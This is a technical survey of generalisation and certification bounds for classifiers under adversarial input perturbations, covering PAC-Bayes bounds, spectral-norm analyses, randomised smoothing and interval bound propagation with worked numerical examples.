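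Suppose the lowest possible clean risk is 5%, a classifier's clean risk is 8%, and 20% of inputs lie within reach of its decision boundary. The theorem implies that the adversarial excess is between 11.5 and 23 percentage points, so the adversarial risk is between 16.5% and 28%. An exact decomposition from earlier work, which Zhang and colleagues also discuss, gives a narrower range. It shows that the robustness gap equals the probability that an input is both correctly classified and within reach of the boundary. Since 8% of inputs are misclassified, at least 12% must meet both conditions. The gap is therefore between 12 and 20 percentage points, and the adversarial risk is between 20% and 28%.

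The new version is less exact, but it is easier to analyse because its susceptibility term doesn't depend on the labels for a given classifier. Zhang and colleagues use it to show that some damage can be unavoidable. For example, a narrow strip of inputs may have a different more likely label from the inputs on either side. A classifier that ignores the strip makes extra errors inside it. If it follows the strip, it gains two stretches of decision boundary, and every input within r of them becomes vulnerable. More data doesn't remove this trade-off, and in the worst case the extra error remains even for a classifier built with full knowledge of the distribution.

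How fast the added error grows with the attacker's reach, r, depends on β, the smoothness of the label probabilities in their least smooth direction, and on α, which is larger when fewer inputs have nearly equal label probabilities. In the worst case, the added error grows like r to the power β(1 + α)/(β + 1) if αβ is below 1, and in proportion to r if αβ is above 1. With β = 1 and α = ½ the power is ¾, so halving r removes only about 40% of the added error. Zhang and colleagues also prove that, for some ranges of r, no classifier can achieve the best possible rates for both clean error and error under attack.

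Their experiments support the geometric account on small problems. In a simulation with 400 training points, they chose how strongly to smooth a classifier based on its validation error on either clean or attacked inputs. When they used clean inputs, susceptibility rose sharply as the attacks grew. Using attacked inputs kept susceptibility much lower but modestly reduced clean accuracy. On breast cancer data with three features, their method had an average error of 6.4% over a range of attack sizes, compared with 6.8% for a neural network trained with PGD and 7.0% for TRADES. These differences are small, and images and program files have far more than three features.

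The theorem also applies to a Bayesian malware detector that averages a fixed set of networks, because the averaged prediction has its own decision boundary. Averaging reduces susceptibility if it moves that boundary away from the inputs, and mutual information doesn't measure that distance. Counting how often an attack such as PGD changes the detector's answer is a more direct test. The count needs no labels, but it gives only a lower estimate of susceptibility, since the attack can miss a change that a better one would find.

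## Bounds for unseen data under attack

PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct" Bayes) theory bounds the average error of a distribution over models on unseen data, whereas the robustness-gap proposition is not a generalisation bound. Extending the theory to attacked inputs requires compromises. One well-known version replaces the worst-case attack with randomly sampled ones, and another covers only linear regression.

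### The PAC-Bayes theorem

Suppose the m training examples are independent draws from the population. Before looking at them, fix a prior P over networks and a small number τ, the acceptable chance that the bound fails. Then, with probability at least 1 − τ, every distribution Q over networks satisfies

E_Q[ R(θ) ] ≤ E_Q[ r(θ) ] + √( ( KL(Q ‖ P) + ln(2√m / τ) ) / (2m) )

R(θ) is the error rate of the network with weights θ on unseen data, r(θ) is its error rate on the training sample, and E_Q averages over networks drawn from Q. The KL divergence measures how far training has moved Q from the prior. The logarithmic term grows with the required confidence, and the whole penalty shrinks as the sample grows.

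For example, with a KL divergence of 5,000 nats, 50,000 training examples and 95% confidence (τ = 0.05), the logarithm is ln(8,944), or 9.1. The penalty is √(5,009.1 / 100,000), which adds about 0.22 to the training error. Raising the confidence to 99.9% barely changes the penalty, because the KL term is much larger than the logarithm. Halving the penalty requires four times as many examples or about a quarter of the KL divergence.

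A sharper version of the theorem limits the divergence between the two error rates, treated as the probabilities of a biased coin:

kl(r ‖ R) ≤ ( KL(Q ‖ P) + ln(2√m / τ) ) / m, where kl(a ‖ b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln( (1 − a)/(1 − b) )

Here r and R are the averages over Q. If the training error in the example is 2%, the square-root version guarantees an error of at most 24.4% on unseen data, and the sharper version guarantees at most 15.1%.

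The theorem suits Bayesian methods because it holds for every Q at once. The trainer can therefore choose Q after seeing the data, and the bound is valid even if Q approximates the posterior poorly. The penalty also contains the same KL divergence as the evidence lower bound, so variational training already penalises it. For a single network with fixed weights, the KL divergence from a Gaussian prior is infinite, so the theorem doesn't directly give a useful bound.

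As in the robustness-gap proposition, the left-hand side is the average error of networks used one at a time, not the error of their combined prediction. Jin and colleagues note that PAC-Bayes theory covers both cases. With two classes, a majority vote can be wrong only when at least half of the networks, weighted by Q, are wrong, so the vote's error is at most twice the average error. The 15.1% above becomes a guarantee that the vote's error is at most 30.2%, even though voting usually lowers the error in practice.

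### Putting the attack into the loss

For a network with fixed weights, the worst error an attacker can cause within the budget is a loss between 0 and 1 that depends only on the weights, the input and the label. The theorem therefore still holds when both error rates are measured on attacked inputs, with the same KL divergence and sample size.

The right-hand side now requires the true worst-case error on the training set, but Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues (2024) point out in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Risk in Stochastic Neural Networks* that PGD gives only a lower bound on that error. One can instead define the loss as the error under a particular PGD procedure. The resulting bound is valid for that procedure, but the error under a stronger attack may exceed it.

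The bound can also be too pessimistic, because in the theorem each network faces the perturbation that is worst for it alone, while a real attacker has to choose one perturbation for the combined prediction. Suppose ten networks each fail on one perturbation of an image, and no two fail on the same one. Their average worst-case error is 100%, but at least nine of the ten are right under any single perturbation, so the vote is always right and the bound is useless. This matters for IG-BNN, which was meant to produce networks with different weak spots.

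When an attack targets the vote directly, each attacked training image depends on Q, which depends on all the other training images. The attacked images are then no longer independent draws from a distribution fixed in advance, so the standard proof doesn't apply to them.

A similar obstacle arises in proofs that slightly shift the weights of a single network. *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization for Message Passing Graph Neural Networks* (2026) defines a separate worst-case input for each setting of the weights, so shifting the weights can also change the worst-case input. The proof has to control the combined effect of both changes on the classifier's margin.

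### Sampled attacks on a majority vote

*A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness* (Viallard, Vidot and colleagues, 2021) avoids the circularity by fixing a distribution of perturbations in advance. This distribution can differ between examples and depend on the prior, but it can't depend on Q. The paper considers two classes, labelled −1 and +1, and a set of voters that each output a number between −1 and +1. The classifier outputs the sign of the voters' Q-weighted average.

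They define two substitutes for the true adversarial risk. The averaged risk is the probability that the vote misclassifies an input after one randomly drawn perturbation. The averaged-max risk is the probability that at least one of n drawn perturbations fools the vote. For any n,

averaged risk ≤ averaged-max risk ≤ true adversarial risk

These three risks can differ widely. If 1% of the perturbations around every input fool the vote, the averaged risk is 1%. With 100 draws, the averaged-max risk is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The true adversarial risk is 100%, because an attacker who searches well always finds one of the damaging perturbations.

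Viallard and colleagues also prove that the true risk exceeds the averaged risk by at most the total variation distance between two distributions of attacked examples. Sampled perturbations produce one distribution, and worst-case perturbations produce the other. In the example this distance is at least 0.99, so the bound allows almost any gap between the two risks. Mustafa and colleagues object that the distance is very hard to estimate in practice, and that the method therefore bounds only a lower limit on the adversarial loss.

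For the averaged risk, the main theorem has nearly the same form as the standard one:

kl( sampled error ‖ averaged error ) ≤ ( KL(Q ‖ P) + ln((m + 1)/τ) ) / m

Both errors are averages over individual voters, so the bound for the vote is again twice as large. The number of perturbations n does not appear in the bound. Perturbed copies of one image depend on each other, so 100 copies of each of 5,000 images count as only 5,000 examples.

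The bound for the averaged-max risk has an extra term that depends on how often the voters share the same worst perturbation among the n sampled ones. If all of them share it, the term can be zero. If ten equally weighted voters each have a different one, the term is at least 0.9. Bounding the risk of the vote doubles this to at least 1.8, which makes the bound useless because a risk cannot exceed 1. The bound therefore favours voters that fail on the same perturbations, which conflicts with the usual reason for building a diverse ensemble.

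### Minimising the bound in training

Viallard and colleagues used small decision trees as voters, with smooth splits so that gradient descent could train them. Training has two stages and uses separate data in each:

1. On about 7,000 images, they adversarially train the trees and the prior weights together, attacking the current vote at every step.
2. On another 5,000 images, they keep the trees fixed and adjust the voting weights Q to minimise the bound itself, again on attacked images.

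To calculate the final bound, they attack the vote defined by the prior and then add small uniform noise to the resulting perturbation, 100 times per image. This follows the rule that the perturbations must not depend on Q. They also use the second set of images to choose among priors from 20 training epochs, which is valid because the bound includes an extra ln 20 to account for the choice.

The experiments cover three pairs of MNIST digits and three pairs of Fashion-MNIST classes. The table gives results for the digits with an ℓ2 budget of 1, when both training and testing used PGD. The voters' outputs are rounded to −1 or +1, and all figures are percentages. The bounds hold with 95% confidence and include the doubling for the vote.

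| Digits | Error under ordinary PGD | Averaged risk | Its bound | Averaged-max risk | Its bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 7 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 6.5 | 2.5 | 14.3 |
| 5 or 6 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 15.7 | 5.5 | 22.7 |
| 4 or 9 | 14.8 | 11.1 | 36.0 | 12.9 | 44.2 |

These bounds are informative because they are below 50%, the error from guessing between two balanced classes. Adversarial training also helped a great deal. On the task of distinguishing 1s from 7s, the undefended vote had an error of 24.5% under PGD and a bound of 57.7% on its averaged risk. Ordinary adversarial training, which doesn't minimise a bound, gave about the same robustness, so the PAC-Bayes stage added a guarantee but little extra protection.

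Without rounding, the extra term made the averaged-max bound useless. On the 1-or-7 task, the bound rose from 14.3% to 138.9%, although the measured risk was nearly the same.

Viallard and colleagues say that their bounds also give guarantees on the classical adversarial risk, because the error under ordinary PGD stayed below them. This evidence covers only particular attacks, and their supplementary results contain exceptions. When they attacked an undefended vote on the 4-or-9 task with repeated fast gradient sign steps, the averaged risk was 15.7% and its bound was 38.7%, but the ordinary version of the attack caused an error of 44.7%. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits only the averaged risk, but it shows that the bound can fail to limit the error from a standard attack.

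A held-out test set can give a tighter guarantee for the same averaged risk. Each pair of digits had about 2,000 test images. With that many images, a measured risk of 2.1% gives a 95% upper limit below 3%, compared with 6.5% from the PAC-Bayes bound. The bound is more useful when data are too scarce to set some aside, or as a training objective.

### A worst case that can be solved by hand

Linear regression removes the need to search for an attack. The model predicts a number, θᵀx, and the residual is r = y − θᵀx. An attacker adds δ to the input, with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε, which changes the residual to r − θᵀδ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |θᵀδ| is at most ε‖θ‖, and it reaches this limit when δ is parallel to θ. The attacker picks whichever of the two directions moves the residual further from zero, so the worst squared error is

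( |r| + ε‖θ‖ )²

For instance, let θ = (3, 4), x = (1, 1) and y = 8. The prediction is 7, the residual is 1 and ‖θ‖ is 5. With ε = 0.1, the worst squared error is (1 + 0.5)² = 2.25. The attack δ = (−0.06, −0.08) achieves this by lowering the prediction to 6.5.

Large weights therefore make a model more vulnerable to attack. A model with ‖θ‖ = 1 and a residual of 1.3 has a higher squared error on the clean input than the model with larger weights, 1.69 against 1. Under the same attack, its error is lower, (1.3 + 0.1)² = 1.96 against 2.25.

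Sabanayagam and colleagues put this formula into a Gaussian likelihood with noise variance σ². The loss for one example, up to a constant, is (|r| + ε‖θ‖)² / (2σ²). With L_ε(θ) as the sum over the training set, their robust posterior, the Gibbs posterior for this loss, is

q_ε(θ) = exp( −L_ε(θ) ) · p(θ) / Z_ε

where p(θ) is a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance v for each weight, and Z_ε makes the total probability one. At ε = 0 this is the ordinary posterior, with normalising constant Z.

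Squared error has no upper limit, so the standard theorem, which assumes losses between 0 and 1, doesn't apply. They use a version for losses whose variability is limited in a certain way. It bounds the expected loss by the training loss plus KL/m and some further terms. For the robust posterior, taking logarithms in the definition gives ln(q_ε/p) = −L_ε − ln Z_ε. Averaging both sides over q_ε and rearranging gives

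E[ L_ε(θ) ] + KL(q_ε ‖ p) = −ln Z_ε

The total training loss and the KL divergence thus collapse into one number. This happens only when the posterior and the loss use the same budget, and otherwise the bound needs extra terms. There are four main cases, where ε′ is the budget at test time and d is the number of features:

| Posterior | Loss on unseen data | Part of the bound that depends on the case |
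|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Clean | −(1/m) ln Z |
| Ordinary | Attacked | −(2/m) ln Z + dε′²v / (σ² − 2mε′²v) |
| Robust | Clean | −(2/m) ln Z_ε + (1/m) ln J |
| Robust | Attacked, ε′ = ε | −(1/m) ln Z_ε |

J is a normalising constant for the clean loss with an added penalty on large weights. Z and J have explicit formulas, and the researchers replace Z_ε with an explicit lower bound. Every bound also includes ln(1/τ)/m and a constant that is larger when the loss is measured under attack. A fifth theorem covers a robust posterior tested at a different attack budget.

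The constant is a serious weakness because it doesn't shrink as the sample grows. It also depends on the length of the true weight vector, which is known only in simulations. The simulation by Sabanayagam and colleagues had five features, σ² = 1/9, v = 0.01 and a true weight vector of squared length 0.5. If inputs have an average squared length of 1, the constant is about 3.2 nats for clean inputs and 7.6 for attacks with ε′ = 0.1, while the average clean loss of the true weights is only about 0.3 nats. They concede that the bounds may look conservative.

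The bound for the ordinary posterior under attack also depends on a condition that the theorem does not list. Its proof uses an integral that is finite only when 2mε′²v is below σ². With the same settings, this condition fails once there are more than 555 training examples, and the guarantee no longer holds. The bound for the robust posterior at its own budget has no such limit.

### What the robust posterior gained

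Sabanayagam and colleagues compared the two posteriors on seven standard regression datasets, with ε = 0.1 in both training and testing. They drew samples by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, so a crude posterior approximation is unlikely to explain the results. With a prior variance of 1/d, the robust posterior had a lower loss under attack on all seven datasets. The largest improvement was on the abalone data, where the loss fell from 1.254 to 1.218 nats. No other improvement exceeded 0.015 nats. On clean data, the robust posterior had a slightly higher loss on five of the seven datasets.

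With a prior variance of 1/100, the ordinary posterior was slightly better under attack on two datasets, which contradicts the researchers' description of the robust posterior as consistently more robust. A tighter prior also gives much of the same protection as the robust posterior. On the abalone data, reducing the variance from 1/10 to 1/100 lowered the ordinary posterior's loss under attack from 1.254 to 1.222, close to the robust posterior's 1.218. This makes sense because the damage depends on ‖θ‖, and a tighter prior favours small weights.

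Parts of the analysis extend to classifiers. Sabanayagam and colleagues also give an explicit worst-case loss for logistic regression, and Mustafa and colleagues give one for a linear classifier with a hinge-type loss. In both cases, the attacker can shift the score by at most ε‖θ‖. A deep network has no such formula, because its gradient changes from one input to the next.

The four certificates cover only regression. Their proofs assume that the labels come from a true linear relationship with Gaussian noise, and they rely on integrals that have closed forms for squared error. The certificates also bound the average loss in nats, whereas the user of a classifier usually wants to know its error rate.

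### Counting training points instead

*Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (Campi, Carè and colleagues, 2025) bounds the adversarial risk without a prior or a KL divergence. It begins with support vector regression, which predicts a band of values around a fitted line or curve. Each data point has an attack region containing every position an attacker could move it to. The adversarial risk is the probability that some part of a new point's region lies outside the band.

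The bound depends on the adversarial complexity, which is the number of training points that meet at least one of two conditions: the point's attack region extends outside the band, or one of the perturbed copies used in training lies exactly on the band's edge. The number of points meeting the first condition measures the error on the training sample, and the number meeting the second shows how closely the band has adjusted to that sample. With high confidence, the true adversarial risk lies between two limits computed from the adversarial complexity and the sample size. As the sample grows, both limits approach the adversarial complexity divided by the sample size. The only condition on the data distribution is that the output has a density for each input.

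In a simulation with 500 training points and 99.99% confidence, a band fitted without regard to attacks had a complexity of 24, which put its adversarial risk between 1.6% and 11%. Training on five positions from each attack region reduced the complexity to 7 and the upper limit to 5.5%, but made the band 13% wider and its predictions therefore less precise. The guarantee covers the whole of each region, including positions not used in training.

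A lower limit is also useful because it shows when a predictor is definitely vulnerable. Campi and colleagues extend the method to other learning problems with a similar optimisation structure, including several support vector methods. The count requires checking whether the band contains each attack region, which is easy for a linear band and common norms. The check can be much harder for curved bands, and testing a grid of points may miss a part of the region that lies outside the band.

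## Bounds for deep networks and whether they say anything

Adversarially trained networks often resist attacks on their training images but fail against the same attacks on new ones. In *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Xiao, Sun and Luo (2023) measured this with VGG-19 networks. The generalisation gap under attack was 9.67 percentage points on MNIST, 51.41 on CIFAR-10 and 78.82 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. For ordinary networks that were not attacked, the gaps were 1.13, 9.21 and 23.61 points.

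Xiao and colleagues also proved an upper bound on the gap under attack. A gap between two error rates cannot exceed 1, but the computed values of this bound range from tens of thousands to trillions. Mustafa and colleagues later obtained bounds below 1 by changing the classifier that the theorem describes.

### From random networks to a single one

PAC-Bayes theory bounds the average error of a distribution over networks, but VGG-19 has one fixed set of weights. To bound the error of a single network, spectral-norm proofs add random noise to its weights and show that the noise hardly changes the output. Neyshabur and colleagues published the proof for clean inputs in 2017. It relies on the margin, which is the score of the true class minus the highest other score. A network is wrong when its margin is zero or less, but on the training sample the proof also counts any margin up to some γ as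 an error.

1. **Perturb the weights.** Every weight receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The prior is a Gaussian with the same σ, centred on zero, so the KL divergence is ‖w‖²/(2σ²), where w is the list of all weights. More noise means a smaller penalty.

2. **Limit the change in output.** The spectral norm ‖W‖₂ of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. A change in an early layer can therefore grow by at most the product of the later layers' spectral norms. For a network with d layers, inputs of length at most B and small noise matrices Uᵢ,

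 change in output ≤ e · B · ∏ ‖Wᵢ‖₂ · Σ ‖Uᵢ‖₂ / ‖Wᵢ‖₂

 The proof then picks σ small enough that, at least half the time, the noise shifts every margin by less than γ/2.

3. **Return to the original network.** The proof discards the noise draws that shift margins further, which roughly doubles the KL divergence at most. Wherever the original network is wrong, every remaining noisy network has a margin below γ/2. The PAC-Bayes theorem limits how often that happens on unseen data, given how often it happens in training. Any training example with such a small margin under a noisy network has a margin below γ under the original one, so only the original network appears in the final bound.

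### Adding the attack

An attack complicates the second step, because noise in the weights can also move the worst-case input. Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, handled this by assuming that the loss gradient with respect to the input always has length at least κ. Without a minimum length, a tiny change in the weights could reverse the gradient's direction and send the attack the opposite way. For a one-step ℓ2 attack, the assumption makes the main part of the bound larger by a factor of 1 + C, where

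C = (ε/κ) · ∏ ‖Wᵢ‖₂ · Σᵢ ∏_{j ≤ i} ‖Wⱼ‖₂

With three layers, each of spectral norm 2, and ε equal to κ, C is 8 × (2 + 4 + 8) = 112. As κ approaches zero, the bound becomes infinite. Farnia and colleagues say that their experiments support the assumption, but it is awkward for a well-trained classifier, because the gradient of the cross-entropy loss approaches zero as the predicted probability of the correct label approaches 1. Their theorems also exclude ReLU, the activation function that VGG uses, and cover only three attacks.

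Xiao and colleagues removed the assumption by comparing the smallest margins of the original and noisy networks within the attack budget. Suppose the original network's smallest margin is 2, and the noise changes the margin at any fixed input by at most 0.5. At the original network's worst input, the noisy network has a margin of at most 2.5, so its smallest margin is also at most 2.5. By the same argument with the networks swapped, it is at least 1.5. The smallest margins therefore differ by at most 0.5, even if the two worst inputs are far apart.

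The resulting bound has the same form as the one for clean inputs, with B + ε in place of B. With probability at least 1 − τ, the error under the worst ℓ2 attack on unseen data exceeds the rate of attacked margins below γ in training by at most a constant times

√( ( (B + ε)² d² h ln(dh) Φ + ln(dm/τ) ) / (γ² m) )

where Φ = ∏ ‖Wᵢ‖₂² · Σ ‖Wᵢ‖_F² / ‖Wᵢ‖₂²

Here h is the width of the widest layer, m is the number of training examples, and ‖W‖_F² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The theorem covers every attack within the budget, known or not. Another version replaces the ℓ2 budget with any set of allowed changes, provided the attacked inputs have bounded length. As with other bounds of this kind, PGD can underestimate the training term but cannot overestimate it.

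### Bounds in the billions

A bound on an error rate is vacuous if it is 1 or more, because every classifier satisfies it. The same applies to a bound on the gap between two error rates. All the bounds that Xiao and colleagues computed are vacuous:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap without an attack | 0.0113 | 0.0921 | 0.2361 |
| Bound on that gap | 1.33 × 10⁴ | 1.34 × 10⁹ | 3.41 × 10¹¹ |
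| Gap under attack | 0.0967 | 0.5141 | 0.7882 |
| Bound on that gap | 3.23 × 10⁴ | 5.97 × 10¹⁰ | 1.66 × 10¹³ |

They list no value for Farnia and colleagues' bound. They acknowledge that their own bound is far too large in practice and call the problem open, with or without an attack.

Much of the excess comes from the product of spectral norms, which treats every layer as stretching its input as much as it can. If 19 layers each have a spectral norm of 2, the product multiplies the bound by 2¹⁹, or about 524,000. But the bound can be vacuous even when the product is 1. For a network with three layers of 100 units, spectral norms of 1 and squared Frobenius norms of 10, trained on 50,000 inputs with B + ε = 10 and γ = 1, the proof gives a bound of about 2,300. The proof must keep changes small for every possible input, so the noise level can be only about 0.00003 per weight, which makes the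 KL divergence 17 billion nats.

Xiao and colleagues suggest that adversarial training generalises worse partly because it produces networks with a larger Φ, but their figures only weakly support this. The bounds rank the three datasets correctly. However, when inputs change from clean to attacked, the bound grows least on MNIST, where the measured gap grows most. The measured gap is multiplied by 8.6 on MNIST, 5.6 on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 on CIFAR-100, while the bound is multiplied by 2.4, 45 and 49 respectively.

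A vacuous bound can still lead to a useful training method. Farnia and colleagues limited the spectral norms of AlexNet, an older image network, during adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Test accuracy rose by 9 points under the one-step attack, by 11 under its multi-step version and by 4 under an attack that penalises large perturbations instead of forbidding them. These gains are evidence that the regulariser works, but they don't make the bound more informative.

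### Smoothing the input

Randomised smoothing takes a different approach, which avoids any analysis of the network's layers. It adds Gaussian noise to the input many times, classifies each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, a 2019 paper, shows that this answer cannot change within a certain ℓ2 distance of the input. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) states the distance as

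R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

In this formula, σ is the noise level on the input, p_A is a lower bound on the probability of the most common answer, and p_B is an upper bound on the probability of any other. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function and is unrelated to the spectral complexity Φ above. Setting p_B to 1 − p_A simplifies the distance to σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

Moving the input by a distance a moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by a. The proof uses the worst possible decision boundary, which is flat and at right angles to that movement. With this boundary, the share of correct copies falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − a/σ), which stays above one half as long as a is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.5, an answer with probability 0.9 is safe within a distance of 0.64, and one with probability 0.99 within 1.16.

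The network only has to classify noisy images well. According to *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), this turns an unsolved problem in robustness into ordinary supervised learning.

### How Mustafa and colleagues got below 1

Mustafa and colleagues smoothed every network in a posterior. Their loss is 0 when a smoothed network gives the right label and its guaranteed distance is at least the attack budget R, and 1 otherwise. This loss is never below the true worst-case loss, and they can estimate it by sampling, without searching for an attack. The PAC-Bayes theorem then bounds the average loss on unseen data in terms of the average loss on the training data.

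The posterior has an independent Gaussian for each weight, as in Adv-BNN. Training has two stages:

1. Adversarial training on part of the data (70% for CIFAR-10, 50% for MNIST) sets the mean of the prior.
2. The rest of the data trains the posterior on ten-step PGD attacks, with an ℓ2 budget of 1 and an objective derived from the PAC-Bayes bound. Each attack targets a network's average prediction over four noisy copies of the image.

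The certificate uses 300 networks drawn from the posterior. For each network and each second-stage training image, 100 noisy copies of the image determine the network's most common answer, and another 10,000 estimate that answer's probability. With 15,000 CIFAR-10 images, this requires about 45 billion classifications. Training and certification took about 30 hours on eight A100 processors. The final bound accounts for the limited numbers of noisy copies, networks and images, and holds with 97% confidence.

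Mustafa and colleagues report non-vacuous bounds for an MNIST network with 4.8 million weights and a CIFAR-10 network with 41 million. They plot the results against the attack budget instead of tabulating them. According to them, the bounds barely exceed the error certified on held-out images, and the larger network has about the same generalisation gap as the smaller one. Adversarial training lowered the certified error on the training images without noticeably widening the gap.

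They describe these as the first non-vacuous risk bounds for models facing an adversary. Viallard and colleagues had reported bounds below 1 three years earlier, but for sampled perturbations and votes of decision trees. The newer bounds cover worst-case perturbations and neural networks.

The certificate includes a correction for the uncertainty from sampling networks. The main text's formula for this correction divides by the number of images, while the appendix's divides by the number of networks. The appendix is right, because the sample consists of networks. With 300 networks, the correction raises a certified training error from 50% to 59%. Dividing by 15,000 images would raise it only to 51%, so any plotted bounds that used the main text's formula are several points too low.

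### Why the bound is so much smaller

The theorem now describes the noisy networks themselves, so the proof no longer has to show that the noise leaves the output almost unchanged. The noise can therefore be much larger, which reduces the KL divergence in proportion to the inverse square of the noise level. Centring the prior on trained weights also reduces the divergence, because it then depends on how far the second stage moves the weights rather than on their total size.

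The trained prior was essential on CIFAR-10. With a prior chosen independently of the data, the posterior did no better than random guessing. This reliance on a trained prior makes the certificate closer to an ordinary test than it first appears. The first stage trains a classifier on 35,000 images, and the remaining 15,000 are new to it. If the second stage changed nothing, the KL divergence would be zero and the bound would amount to a held-out test on those 15,000 images. The KL term accounts for the changes that the second stage does make to the networks. Removing the KL penalty from training improved the training error but made the bound vacuous.

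Noise in the weights doesn't provide the robustness. For a linear classifier, an attack of length ε can shift the score by ε‖w‖, and random noise usually makes ‖w‖ larger. With 100 weights, ‖w‖ = 1 and a noise level of 0.1 per weight, ‖w‖ typically rises to about 1.4, so the same attack can shift the score about 40% further. Mustafa and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear classifiers and argue that smoothing the input compensates for it. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, single networks trained without smoothing made more errors under PGD attacks than the certified upper bound for smoothed networks. Smoothing had to be part of training, since adding it to normally trained networks gave poor certificates.

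### What the certificate covers

The certificate bounds the average error of smoothed networks drawn one at a time from the posterior. As with other PAC-Bayes bounds, the bound doubles for their majority vote, so a value above 50% guarantees nothing about the vote. Even for a single random network, a non-vacuous bound can be too weak to be useful. With ten balanced classes, guessing has an error of 90%, so a non-vacuous bound of 95% does not show that the network beats guessing.

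The guarantee also applies only to ℓ2 attacks. On CIFAR-10, a perturbation within the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 can have an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74. With σ = 0.5 and 10,000 noisy copies, the guaranteed distance is at most about 1.6, even if the classifier gives every copy the same label, so the guarantee can't cover the full ℓ∞ budget for any image. Other attacks need other kinds of noise. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) derives guarantees against attackers who may change a limited number of discrete features by any amount.

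Like every bound of this type, it assumes that new inputs come from the same source as the training data, so it would not cover, for example, new families of malware that differ from the programs in the training set.

Smoothing reduces accuracy because the noise hides detail that the network needs. Mustafa and colleagues found that halving σ to 0.25 improved the bounds for small attacks but made them collapse at attack budgets of 0.7 and above. Some collapse is unavoidable, since smoothing with 10,000 noisy copies can't guarantee a distance above about 0.8 at that noise level. Training against stronger attacks improved robustness to large perturbations but gave worse bounds at budgets below 0.2. Prediction is also slow, because each one requires many passes through the network.

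### Bounds from 2025 and 2026

*Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (Jin, Yi and Huang, 2025) bounds the vote's error directly, which avoids the doubling. Its classifier adds noise to both the weights and the input, and the bound holds for any attack within a guaranteed ℓ2 distance. The theory covers two-class problems. Both the bound and the distance depend on the product of spectral norms, so deep networks are likely to have the same problem as before. The 2026 bound by Jin and colleagues, which allows for correlated weights, also contains this product.

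*Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (Yi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reduces a different source of looseness. The older proofs add equal noise to every weight, although some weights affect the output much more than others. The new framework lowers the KL divergence by adding more noise to the weights that affect the output less. Its bounds match or improve on earlier ones for several architectures. These results are for clean inputs, but the argument about smallest margins may extend them to attacked inputs.

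*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (Than and Phan, 2025) reports much smaller, non-vacuous bounds for 30 unaltered networks trained on ImageNet (1.2 million photographs). One vision transformer with a validation error of 0.2 has a bound of 0.3. The bounds apply only to clean error, and the theorem behind them can't be correct as stated.

The theorem divides the input space into regions and bounds the error on new images by the training error plus a term that depends on how many training examples fall in each region, but not on the network. For 1.2 million examples spread evenly over 100 regions, this term is about 0.25 at 95% confidence. The theorem doesn't restrict the training method, so it should also hold for a network that memorises its training images and mislabels everything else. That network's training error is zero, so the theorem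 bounds its error on new images by about 0.25, but its actual error is close to 1. The proof appears to go wrong where it treats the trained network as fixed while averaging over the random sample it was trained on.

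## Training and certifying a posterior with interval bounds

A robustness certificate proves that no attack within the budget can change a classifier's answer on a given input. Certificates from randomised smoothing hold only with high probability, whereas interval bound propagation computes a range certain to contain every output the attacker could cause. *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness* (Wicker, Chen and colleagues, 2021) built this calculation into Bayesian training. The paper's best CIFAR-10 classifier provably withstands every allowed attack on about half of the test images, but only at a budget of 1/255, an eighth of the usual one.

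### A likelihood that includes the worst attack

Wicker and colleagues mix the ordinary likelihood of a training example, p(y | x, θ), with the lowest value that an attacker can give it:

λ · p(y | x, θ) + (1 − λ) · min over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of p(y | x + δ, θ)

The robust likelihood is a weighted average of the true class's probability on the clean input and its probability under the worst attack, with weights λ = 0.25 and 1 − λ = 0.75. Suppose network A gives the true class 0.9 on the clean input and 0.2 under the worst attack, while network B gives it 0.8 and 0.6. The ordinary likelihood is higher for A, but the robust likelihood is 0.375 for A and 0.65 for B, so the posterior shifts towards B.

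Wicker and colleagues describe the robust likelihood as a well-defined probability, but its values over all labels need not sum to one, as with other worst-case likelihoods. The resulting posterior is therefore better described as a Gibbs posterior. This doesn't weaken the certificates, which depend only on the trained networks.

### One neuron by hand

Finding the exact minimum in the robust likelihood is NP-complete, so no known method solves it efficiently for every network. Interval bound propagation instead computes a lower bound by working out the range of each unit in turn.

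Suppose a neuron multiplies its input z by a weight w, adds 0.1 and replaces any negative result with zero. The attacker can move z anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. If the weight is fixed at 0.25, the product lies between 0.10 and 0.15, so the output is between 0.20 and 0.25.

Now let the weight also vary, from −0.5 to 1. The smallest and largest products must occur at the ends of the two intervals, so four multiplications are enough:

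| | z = 0.4 | z = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| w = −0.5 | −0.20 | −0.30 |
| w = 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The product lies between −0.30 and 0.60. Adding 0.1 gives a range from −0.20 to 0.70, and replacing negative values with zero narrows it to 0 to 0.70. This is 14 times as wide as the range for the fixed weight. A neuron with several inputs adds the lower ends of its products and, separately, the upper ends. Its output range then becomes an input range for the next layer.

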